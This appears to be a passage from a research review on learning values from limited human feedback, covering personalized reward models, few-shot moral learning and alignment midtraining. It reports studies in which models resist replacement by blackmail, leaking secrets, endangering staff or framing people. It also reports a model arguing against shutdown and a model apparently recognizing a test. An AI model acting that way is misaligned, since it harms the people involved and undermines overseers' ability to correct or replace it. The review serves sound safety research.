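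Taken at face value, these results mean that the recoverable part of the preferences has a single dimension. That would be an extreme version of the post's claim, but the method couldn't predict a third of the choices, and these may reflect individual values it couldn't detect. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could detect such values at all. In artificial data where users often wanted opposite things, a user's own direction was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. They also planted two opposed groups in the real PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong disagreement, but it might miss weaker disagreement or disagreement that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

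Eldagla and colleagues also found that the software released with LoRe formatted rejected answers differently from preferred ones. A model could therefore tell them apart by their brackets and quotation marks, including in the test data. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### Minority preferences

A preference can disappear from a low-dimensional summary because few people hold it. Suppose 100 people differ in how much they like brief answers, and this taste has a variance of 1. Five of them also object to jokes about their religion, which we code as a weight of 1 for those five and 0 for the other 95. The objection has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or about 4.5% of the total. A summary with just enough dimensions to explain 95% of the variance will therefore keep the taste for brevity and drop the objection.

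Vodrahalli and colleagues' procedure also leaves out rare preferences. They began with 230 categories of preference and kept only those that appeared in at least 1% of the data, so a category that appeared in 180 of the 18,319 comparisons would have been dropped.

With only one direction, LoRe can't represent a minority who want the opposite of what the majority wants, because its weights cannot be negative. On Eldagla and colleagues' artificial data, it scored 51% with one direction, no better than guessing, while their own model, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe matched that with two directions, since one of them could point the opposite way.

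In some areas people rarely disagree so sharply. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports that 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces weighted the same dimensions differently, but none read a dimension in reverse. Moral and political questions are less likely to follow this pattern, because one person may approve of what another condemns.

A model that gives everyone the same answer will not serve a minority, even if it represents the minority's preference. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer means 49% of users never get the one they prefer, while choosing answers in proportion to their popularity gives every user the wrong one about half the time. They propose giving each user their own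 weights on a shared set of features. This helps only if the features include what the minority cares about.

### Few dimensions and short descriptions

Some replies to the post dispute what "low-dimensional" means. One commenter cites emergent misalignment as further evidence of low dimensionality. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly much more broadly, and researchers can often control this behavior through one or a few internal directions. Another commenter replies that such a direction only indicates where something falls on a scale of goodness that the model already has. A model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but sending an alien a single 16-bit number wouldn't explain what an elephant is.

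The number of dimensions in a set of preferences doesn't determine how long its description is. A rule that rewards only informed consent has one dimension, but a full statement of what counts as informed consent could run to many pages. One sentence is enough to describe a rule that gives equal weight to the interests of a thousand groups, even though that rule has a thousand dimensions. Abbeel and Ng's *k* leaves out the length of the features' descriptions because the learner already has the features. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* uses a measure closer to description length. The number of demonstrations its method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of demonstrations.

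The commenter who raised emergent misalignment accepts the point about directions but argues that a model's conception of goodness can't be enormous, because a model with eight billion parameters fits in about eight gigabytes and also has to store everything else it has learned. That is a real upper limit but a very loose one, since eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, more than enough for a long list of exceptions.

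Another objection concerns the evolutionary story. A person's values depend on experience as well as on innate rewards, and experience contains a lot of detail, so simple rewards can produce complicated values, just as a language model learns complicated things from a simple training objective. The same commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck is needed to explain whatever simplicity values have, since any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias toward simple solutions. Even the innate part may not be short, since the post notes that Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain it draws on, talks about thousands of lines of pseudocode for the brainstem's steering system.

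### The predicted elbow

The post proposes testing whether predictions of a person's choices improve quickly with the first comparisons and then level off. If the person's values have *k* dimensions, the leveling off should come somewhere between the order of *k* log *k* and the order of *k*² comparisons. For *k* near 10, the post's estimate is about 150 comparisons. This is above both 10 × ln 10, which is about 23, and 10², which is 100, so it depends on constants that the post doesn't specify.

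Nobody appears to have run this test as described, with value-related questions and enough comparisons per person to see a bend at 150. Some experiments cover part of the range. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalized reward model reached 59.8% accuracy with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Luo and colleagues saw accuracy level off after about 15 examples. Both started from models that had already learned a great deal about preferences, so the points where accuracy levels off show how many examples it takes to adjust such a model, which may be far fewer than the number of dimensions would suggest.

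Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights, even among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. Their results therefore contain no personal learning curve in which to look for an elbow. An elbow would also be hard to interpret, because accuracy can level off regardless of the number of dimensions if people answer inconsistently or the model lacks the right features.

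### What gets through human feedback

The post treats whatever passes through the brain's narrow channels as the person's values. In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), the narrow channel comes after the values and can distort them. In Cao's account of feedback, people first compress what they want into a judgment, because their attention and reasoning are limited, then express it as a signal, such as a click on the better answer. The signal can't carry more information about their values than the narrower of these two stages lets through.

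Suppose there are *M* equally likely sets of values, each calling for a different action, and the wrong action always costs at least *L*. If the signal carries at most *C* bits about the values, Cao's result puts the average loss at no less than

*L* × (1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*).

With 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 4 bits, the floor is *L* × (1 − 5/10), or half of *L*. With about a million possibilities and the same capacity, it is three quarters of *L*. Lowering the floor to a tenth of *L* with 1,024 possibilities would require a capacity of at least 8 bits.

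This formula supports the post's conclusion better than Abbeel and Ng's theorem does, because it gives a necessary condition. Specifying ten weights at two bits each takes 20 bits, while specifying a thousand takes 2,000. But log₂ *M* is the number of bits needed to identify someone's values among the candidates, so the requirement depends directly on description length and only indirectly on the number of dimensions.

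The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the floor. This assumes that each case has its own hidden target and that the learner receives one signal about it. If the same values lie behind many judgments, the information can add up, and three 4-bit signals could in principle identify one of 1,024 possibilities. But more data do not help when every signal loses the same information, as when most annotators make the same mistakes. Cao adds that once a model has learned what the signals convey about values, further training tends to fit the regularities of the channel itself, which could help explain sycophancy. The theory includes no measurements of how many bits real feedback carries.

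How a developer collects comparisons also affects what a model can learn from them. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on error that stays above zero when the number of raters is fixed, however many examples each one provides. For a fixed total number of examples, the bound is lowest when every example comes from a different rater, which seems to favour asking many people one question each. But Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from an earlier result that one comparison per user may not reveal which option is best on average, even with unlimited users.

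Suppose, for example, that 60% of people value option A two points more than option B, and 40% value B four points more than A. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 points. In the standard model of noisy choice, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so A wins about 54% of single comparisons. A population in which everyone slightly preferred A would produce the same 54%. Asking each person several times distinguishes the two cases by showing how consistently, and so how strongly, each person prefers one option. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only logarithmically as the options get closer in average value, and one of their algorithms needs only a constant number on average.

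## Learning people's moral ratings from a few examples

Abbeel and Ng's learner was given a list of features an expert might care about. Nobody has such a list for moral judgments, but people can say how similar two actions are without naming the features they used. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave these similarity judgments to a simple program that had to learn which actions people approve of. After receiving ratings for only 25 actions, the program rarely made immoral choices among 25 others it had never tried.

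Wynn and colleagues used a small, fixed number of rated actions and varied the similarity judgments. Their experiment therefore tests what a learner with few examples needs, but it can't show that having few examples creates structure.

### Fifty actions

Wynn and colleagues took 50 short statements from the justice portion of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, and rewrote them as actions. Some are clearly wrong, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and others are harmless or odd, such as demanding hot dogs from a Mexican restaurant. Two hundred people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten aspects: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, social status, popularity, enjoyability or difficulty. Each score the program had to learn was the average of 20 people's ratings.

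Another 200 people each rated how similar the actions were in 140 pairs, without being told what kind of similarity to consider. Their 28,000 answers gave each of the 1,225 pairs more than 20 ratings. Wynn and colleagues also obtained similarities from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the sentences are. The other four were GPT models, which rated the pairs directly.

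Representational alignment is how closely two learners agree about which things are similar. Wynn and colleagues measured it as the rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's. It ranged from 0.06 for the worst models to 0.40 for GPT-4. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How one rating informs others

The learning task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the reward for that option only. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose from ten actions drawn at random from its 25 and received the chosen action's average human rating, with noise of about one point. Trying an action once therefore almost revealed its rating. A choice rated below 50 counted as bad. In a second phase, the program chose among the other 25 actions for another 1,000 steps without learning further.

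This example uses four of the actions, with invented ratings and similarities. Refusing to pay for a taxi ride has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing the quarter, and giving customers the table they reserved has a similarity of 0.6 to buying a coffee. All other pairs have a similarity of 0. Before any feedback, the program predicts a neutral 50 for every action.

Suppose the program steals the quarter and receives a rating of 10, 40 points below neutral. It applies 0.8 of that difference to its prediction for cheating the taxi driver, which falls to 50 − 0.8 × 40 = 18. The program can now avoid cheating the driver without having tried it. Next it buys the coffee and receives 80, which raises its prediction for the reserved table to 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68.

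| Action | At the start | After the theft | After the coffee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing a quarter | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusing to pay for a taxi | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Buying a coffee | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Giving customers their reserved table | 50 | 50 | 68 |

With more ratings, the program also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The general formula is

predictions = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*,

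where *y* lists the ratings received so far, measured from neutral, *K*\* holds the similarities between rated and new actions, and *K* holds the similarities among the rated ones. Suppose the program also tries a second theft, which has a rating of 10, a similarity of 0.9 to the first and a similarity of 0.8 to the taxi. Simply adding the two effects would push the taxi's prediction to −14. The formula gives about 16, because the second theft adds little that the first had not already shown.

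With a bad similarity table, a model generalizes the same ratings to the wrong actions. As a control, Wynn and colleagues defined similarity by the length of the descriptions. Their description of the theft is 38 characters long, the coffee 47 and the taxi 55. The rating for theft therefore counts more against buying a coffee than against cheating the taxi driver.

### Harmful choices during and after learning

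The number of bad choices per 1,000 steps differed enormously between human similarity and similarity by length.

| Aspect rated | Learning, human similarity | Learning, length | Unseen actions, human similarity | Unseen actions, length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |

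Human similarity judgments were less useful for compassion and enjoyability, where the program still chose badly 410 and 398 times, respectively, among unseen actions. People may judge the similarity of these actions mainly by features that matter for fairness, perhaps because the examples are about justice.

Length is also a very weak baseline, so comparing the 20 language models is more informative. For nine of the ten aspects, models with more human-like similarities earned higher average ratings on unseen actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty. Wynn and colleagues attribute the one exception, difficulty, to differences in people's abilities.

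The evidence for safer learning is less consistent. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices during the learning phase. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices had ratings just under 50, while seriously bad choices were rarer. That is a reasonable defence, but the result then depends on the rating below which a choice counts as bad.

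Wynn and colleagues also tested less accurate similarity tables in a simulation with artificial moral scores. They computed a table from the true scores, then gradually degraded it by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recomputing the similarities. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, more accurate tables went with fewer immoral choices (rank correlation between −0.70 and −0.80). Below a certain accuracy, the programs did worse than a standard method that ignores similarities and learns about each action separately. Because the original table was computed from the true moral scores, the simulation shows only that the method works when similarity tracks morality. The evidence that people's sense of similarity does track morality comes only from the experiments with human judgments.

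Their mathematical analysis suggests that, in simplified cases, misjudging the similarity between a rated action and a new one hurts performance more than misjudging the similarity between two rated actions. The language models' results fit this prediction. For morality, performance on unseen actions correlated at 0.77 with alignment on pairs of one rated and one unseen action, but at only 0.50 with alignment on pairs of rated actions.

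### Models that do well without human-like structure

Human-like similarity helped in these experiments, but a learner might also succeed with a different structure. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, examined this possibility for images. They imagine a teacher who conveys where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the car?" If the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with a fraction ε of the answers, each answer carries at most

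1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With 10% disagreement this is 0.53 bits, so the student needs about twice as many answers as one who agrees completely. At 40% it is 0.03 bits, and the student needs about 34 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who disagrees 90% of the time can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at middling alignment.

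Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. Each model learned new image categories from one to 80 examples per category. The five most aligned models learned best and the five nearest the average learned worst, with the five least aligned in between. This U-shaped pattern remained after they corrected for each model's accuracy on its original training task. A similar pattern appeared when the models were tested on recognising familiar objects in paintings, toys and other renditions. By one measure of alignment, accuracy on this test was 62% for the most aligned group, 39% for the middle group and 51% for the least aligned.

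Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category, and less when the images differed from those used to measure alignment. The result is also correlational. Larger models and models with more pretraining often had both higher alignment and better few-shot learning, so alignment may partly be a sign of good training.

The models least aligned with people matter most for the claim that learning from little data requires human-like structure. Almost all models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. This was presumably because they had another kind of useful structure, not because they systematically reversed human judgments, as low-alignment models do in the theory. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for learning from limited data but not necessary.

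The requirement may be stricter for values, because what must be learned is a set of human judgments. Wynn and colleagues gradually blended each language model's similarities with people's and found that performance improved for every model, with no sign that partial alignment was harmful. But a similarity table only has to predict people's approval, and it could do that without matching their sense of similarity in other respects. In a control task where the program had to learn the lengths of descriptions, it made 31 bad choices during learning when it used similarity by length and 72 when it used human similarity.

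### Structure that comes before the ratings

The similarity table in the moral experiments stayed fixed, so the ratings could not have produced it. It came from 28,000 human answers or from a language model's earlier training, and the program used the 25 rated actions only to learn which regions of the table people approve of. With ratings for all 50 actions, the program could have ignored similarity altogether. Scarcity made it depend on a structure it already had. This is weaker than the claim that scarcity creates structure, but it fits the idea that pretraining makes a rule easier to learn.

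In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons someone might choose either side of a moral dilemma and condensed these into ten dimensions, such as privacy and adherence to tradition. They then predicted each participant's choices from 20 answers, using these ten dimensions or ten random ones. Accuracy on held-out choices was higher with the meaningful dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. With more answers, accuracy rose steadily for the meaningful dimensions but hardly changed for the random ones. So limiting a learner to a few dimensions is not enough if they are the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues' random directions did much better, but they used 100 directions rather than ten.

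Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some participants correct the model's guesses about why they had made their choices. These corrections helped most after the first few answers and less as participants gave more. We would expect this if a learner relies on outside structure mainly while its own data are scarce.

A model with a lot of prior knowledge may still be unable to learn from a few examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 132 people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. For each person, the models saw 20 decisions and then predicted the next 20. The examples barely improved the models' accuracy, which ended up between 51% and 64%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82%, and a decision tree reached 77%.

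The small models had an advantage because the experimenters had already selected the features that could matter. Patients differed only in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The language models had to find a particular person's priorities while overriding whatever they had already learned about kidneys, alcohol and fairness. When Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 3,960 decisions pooled from everyone, its accuracy rose from 58% to 77%.

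By contrast, most of the nine chat models that played Wynn and colleagues' bandit game in text made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the worst made about three. These models had probably already learned what most people think of theft, so the ratings added little. For such models, predicting an average moral judgment is much easier than predicting how one person differs from it.

A language model's internal structure also appears to affect what it learns from training on a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values in the model's internal activity predicted how far training on one shifted the other, with a rank correlation of up to 0.45. The similarity of the values' written descriptions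 had almost no predictive power, with a correlation of 0.05. They used at least 4,000 examples per value, so the effects of training partly followed existing structure even when data was plentiful.

More data may not improve that structure either. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used 251,334 human moral judgments to train models in two ways. Ordinary preference training taught the models to give the right verdicts 69% to 78% of the time, but the correlation between their internal similarities and people's stayed near 0.05. Training the similarities directly raised the correlation to 0.24 to 0.28. This improved explicit verdicts only modestly, but it generally made the models harder to trick into harmful answers, while preference training made them easier to trick.

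## Teaching a language model values with few demonstrations

The program that learned moral ratings from 25 actions relied on a table of similarities it already had. Two studies from May 2026 deliberately gave language models a comparable head start. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a Model Spec before fine-tuning them on demonstrations of good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, rewrote the demonstrations to explain why an action was right. Both methods matched the low misbehaviour rates of the alternatives they were compared with, using far fewer demonstrations. Only demonstrations were scarce here, since both teams had enough training text.

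### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues started with conversations in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They then wrote two specs that justify the same preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by a liking for American things.

Model spec midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on varied documents that discuss the spec. A language model writes these documents to resemble ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant. Li and colleagues put one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, through this stage with the affordability spec and another copy with the American spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

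The two models then differed on topics the conversations never mentioned. The affordability model more often preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the documents. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalized less well.

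The documents could work in two ways. They might teach a model to like affordable things directly, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate these effects by repeating the experiment on six open models. They measured how strongly each model favoured a value and calculated

(documents and cheese − cheese alone) − (documents alone − neither).

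A result is positive if the documents and the conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five showed no detectable effect. Llama scored +0.16 for the American value but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo scored +0.01 for the American value and +0.20 for affordability. In three models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

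Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original materials and used one training run per condition, compared with four in the original study. Even so, their results are stronger evidence that the documents have a direct effect than that they control what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

### Why a few demonstrations fit many values

The cheese conversations fit at least three explanations. The assistant may like affordable things, it may like American things, or it may just like those cheeses. More conversations of the same kind would not help a Bayesian learner choose between these explanations. New data multiply the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. If both explanations predict the same choices, that ratio is 1, and even a thousand demonstrations leave the odds unchanged. The demonstrations are underspecified, meaning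 that they do not determine which value the model should learn. The problem is low task diversity more than a small number of examples, because no conversation covers a case where the explanations predict different choices. The learner therefore favors whichever explanation it found more probable at the start. Documents can change those starting probabilities, much as pretraining can make a rule easier to learn.

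Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model behaves the way AI systems tend to behave in the stories it was pretrained on. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name.

A few demonstrations can reverse even a strong initial preference for one explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the documents have made affordability 17 times as probable as a preference for American things. The model then trains on a conversation in which the assistant recommends an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one. If that choice has a probability of 95% under the American explanation and 5% under affordability, the conversation divides the odds in favor of affordability by 19, making the American explanation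 slightly more probable. Five such conversations would reverse even odds of a million to one.

Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model can follow a charter of rules loosely based on egalitarian principles, or seek profit by choosing the cheapest crews. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest option 92% of the time.

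They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest option 46% of the time. The replacements were only 2% of the demonstrations, but the other 98% contained no evidence about the motive. An ideal Bayesian learner would probably have switched completely, so the profit documents seem to have had some lasting effect. If most human feedback is ambiguous in this way, a systematic error in a small part of it could determine which value a model learns.

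The effect of the documents also depended on the training method. In a version of the experiment with a Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

When demonstrations fit more than one rule, a model can also learn one that is too simple. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* described training Gemini 3 Flash on examples of it asking for clarification when a question was unclear. The trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but "always ask" fitted them as well as "ask when the question is unclear" and is a shorter rule. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems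 of this kind.

### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own, usually to protect itself or its goals. In the tests, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

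The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools, so they looked very different from the tests. The main comparison method used no documents. Its demonstrations included written reasoning, as in an existing technique called deliberative alignment.

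| Rate of misbehaviour | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents with demonstrations worked much better than using either alone. The combination's advantage over the comparison method was much larger for the older model, Qwen2.5, than for Qwen3.

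Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens, to find out how many demonstrations the documents could replace. Models that had trained on the documents misbehaved less at every number of demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of misbehavior. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

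The advantage of midtraining can disappear with enough demonstrations. On Qwen3, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually worked about as well without midtraining as with it, and the misbehaviour rate approached zero in both cases. Since neither method could improve much further on this test, Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed to compare them at that scale. They also ran the sweep only once.

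Baines and colleagues largely confirmed the main result. They measured misbehaviour in the released models at 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the published figures. They then replaced some of the demonstrations with responses that violated the spec. The midtraining documents gave some protection against these bad demonstrations, but much less in Qwen2.5 than in Qwen3. With 2% of demonstrations replaced, misbehaviour in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. With 20% replaced, the midtrained model was back at the level it had before any of this training. Qwen3 didn't return to its original level until 80% were replaced.

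The method can also make a model less capable. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that the released Qwen3 models had lost accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They attribute the loss to the demonstrations, which Claude had written in a style unfamiliar to Qwen3. When they mixed in answers that Qwen3 had written to unrelated questions, the models regained most of the lost accuracy and misbehaviour stayed low.

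The researchers also continued training the released models on harmless examples unrelated to the spec. At the worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the midtrained model had lost 39%. This was a single run, but it suggests that midtraining can make good behaviour more durable as well as reduce the number of demonstrations needed to teach it.

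### Reasons compared with demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. They first tried to fix this by generating situations similar to the tests and training the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which it behaved well. It still misbehaved 15% of the time.

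Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the model's role, be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model still did the right thing in every transcript, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

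This is good evidence that a demonstration's content matters beyond the action it shows. It is weaker evidence that only the reasons mattered, because the instruction also encouraged the model to be honest and to let people make the final decision.

Their most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", was less similar to the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For example, a security specialist at an electricity company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and recommends leaving the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of this dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved near-test transcripts.

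| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Near-test situations, right actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test situations, right actions with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on difficult advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. It may have learned a shortcut, such as recognizing that kind of test.

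Small size alone did not make the advice dataset work. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response while consulting the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Google DeepMind likewise concluded that critique and rewriting were the most important stage to get right.

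Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third broke each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were the same length, and they used the same amount of training data for all three. Explaining the values and adding subrules each reduced misbehaviour compared with the rules alone.

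Reasons had a clearer advantage in preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. With rules alone, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons to 2% and 0%.

An explanation lengthens a spec but may remove the need for a list of subrules, which would fit the argument from scarcity. Adding subrules also helped, however, presumably because a longer list covers more situations.

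De la Fuente and Conmy tested a very simple version of the idea. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%, though that sentence states a policy without giving a reason for it. An irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the rate too, to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain. Part of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore come from something other than what the reasons mean.

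For richer behaviours, researchers compared responses containing explicit reasons with versions that kept the recommendation but replaced those reasons with ordinary practical ones. Explicit reasons strengthened the model's concern for animals on new questions, but also its tendency to argue against being shut down, which developers would not want. Explicit reasons can apparently help both good and bad values generalize.

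In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said that the model must follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to the United States. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. The models differed little in harmfulness, honesty or how they justified breaking the rules.

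This was a harder test than the one Li and colleagues used, because the later training worked directly against the rules. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the training only once for each constitution. The reasons were rather artificial, such as the claim that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on people trusting its products. The result suggests that attaching just any reason to a rule is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about reasons that explain the rule well.

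### What was actually scarce

The model that needed sixty times fewer demonstrations also trained on the documents, so it may have trained on slightly more text overall. If an average demonstration contained 500 tokens (an invented figure), 75,000 demonstrations would contain 37.5 million tokens, while 1,250 demonstrations and the documents together would contain 41.6 million.

The saving also did not necessarily reduce the amount of human work, since language models wrote both the documents and the demonstrations. People's main contribution was the spec, which is already a fairly short description of the desired values. Much of the compression expected of a learner in the argument from scarcity had therefore happened before training began.

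Larger datasets did better than smaller ones of the same kind in two sets of experiments, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of demonstrations by itself produced more general values. Li and colleagues came close to testing the effect of scarcity alone, because they varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the documents fixed. Misbehaviour in Qwen3 approached zero at the largest sizes. Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour from 3% to 1% by increasing the near-test data with ethical reasoning from about 30 million to 85 million tokens. Blackmail also kept declining as they increased their collection of documents about the constitution to 350 million tokens.

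The difficult-advice dataset did better per token than the near-test data, but the two datasets differed in subject, format and quality as well as size. The result therefore shows that a small dataset can be enough when its content is right. Showing that the small size itself helped would require a comparison with a larger set of equally good advice.

A similar difference in quantity affects the comparison in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals and tested it on moral reasoning in unfamiliar situations. A model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. But the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million, compared with 0.19 million). The first model's advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

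Brazilek and Tidmarsh also restricted training to low-rank changes, hoping to force the model to learn general features instead of specific patterns. The comparison between documents and answers does not test whether this works.

A large supply of documents isn't enough either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems chose well or badly. These documents affected models' answers to questions close to the training material. After training on mathematics and coding, however, models trained on the documents about good AI systems did not behave consistently better in realistic conversations or agentic tasks than models trained on the documents about bad ones.

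OpenAI left out safety training after the stories to isolate the stories' effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about documents followed by demonstrations, the combination that worked for Li and colleagues. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about AI systems and Li and colleagues' explained a particular model's spec.

Baines and colleagues found one case in which more demonstrations made generalization worse. They midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, and then fine-tuned them on solutions that demonstrated four of its rules. They tested how often the models used four other rules that appeared only in the documents.

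| Use of undemonstrated rules | No demonstrations | 256 training examples | 1,024 training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
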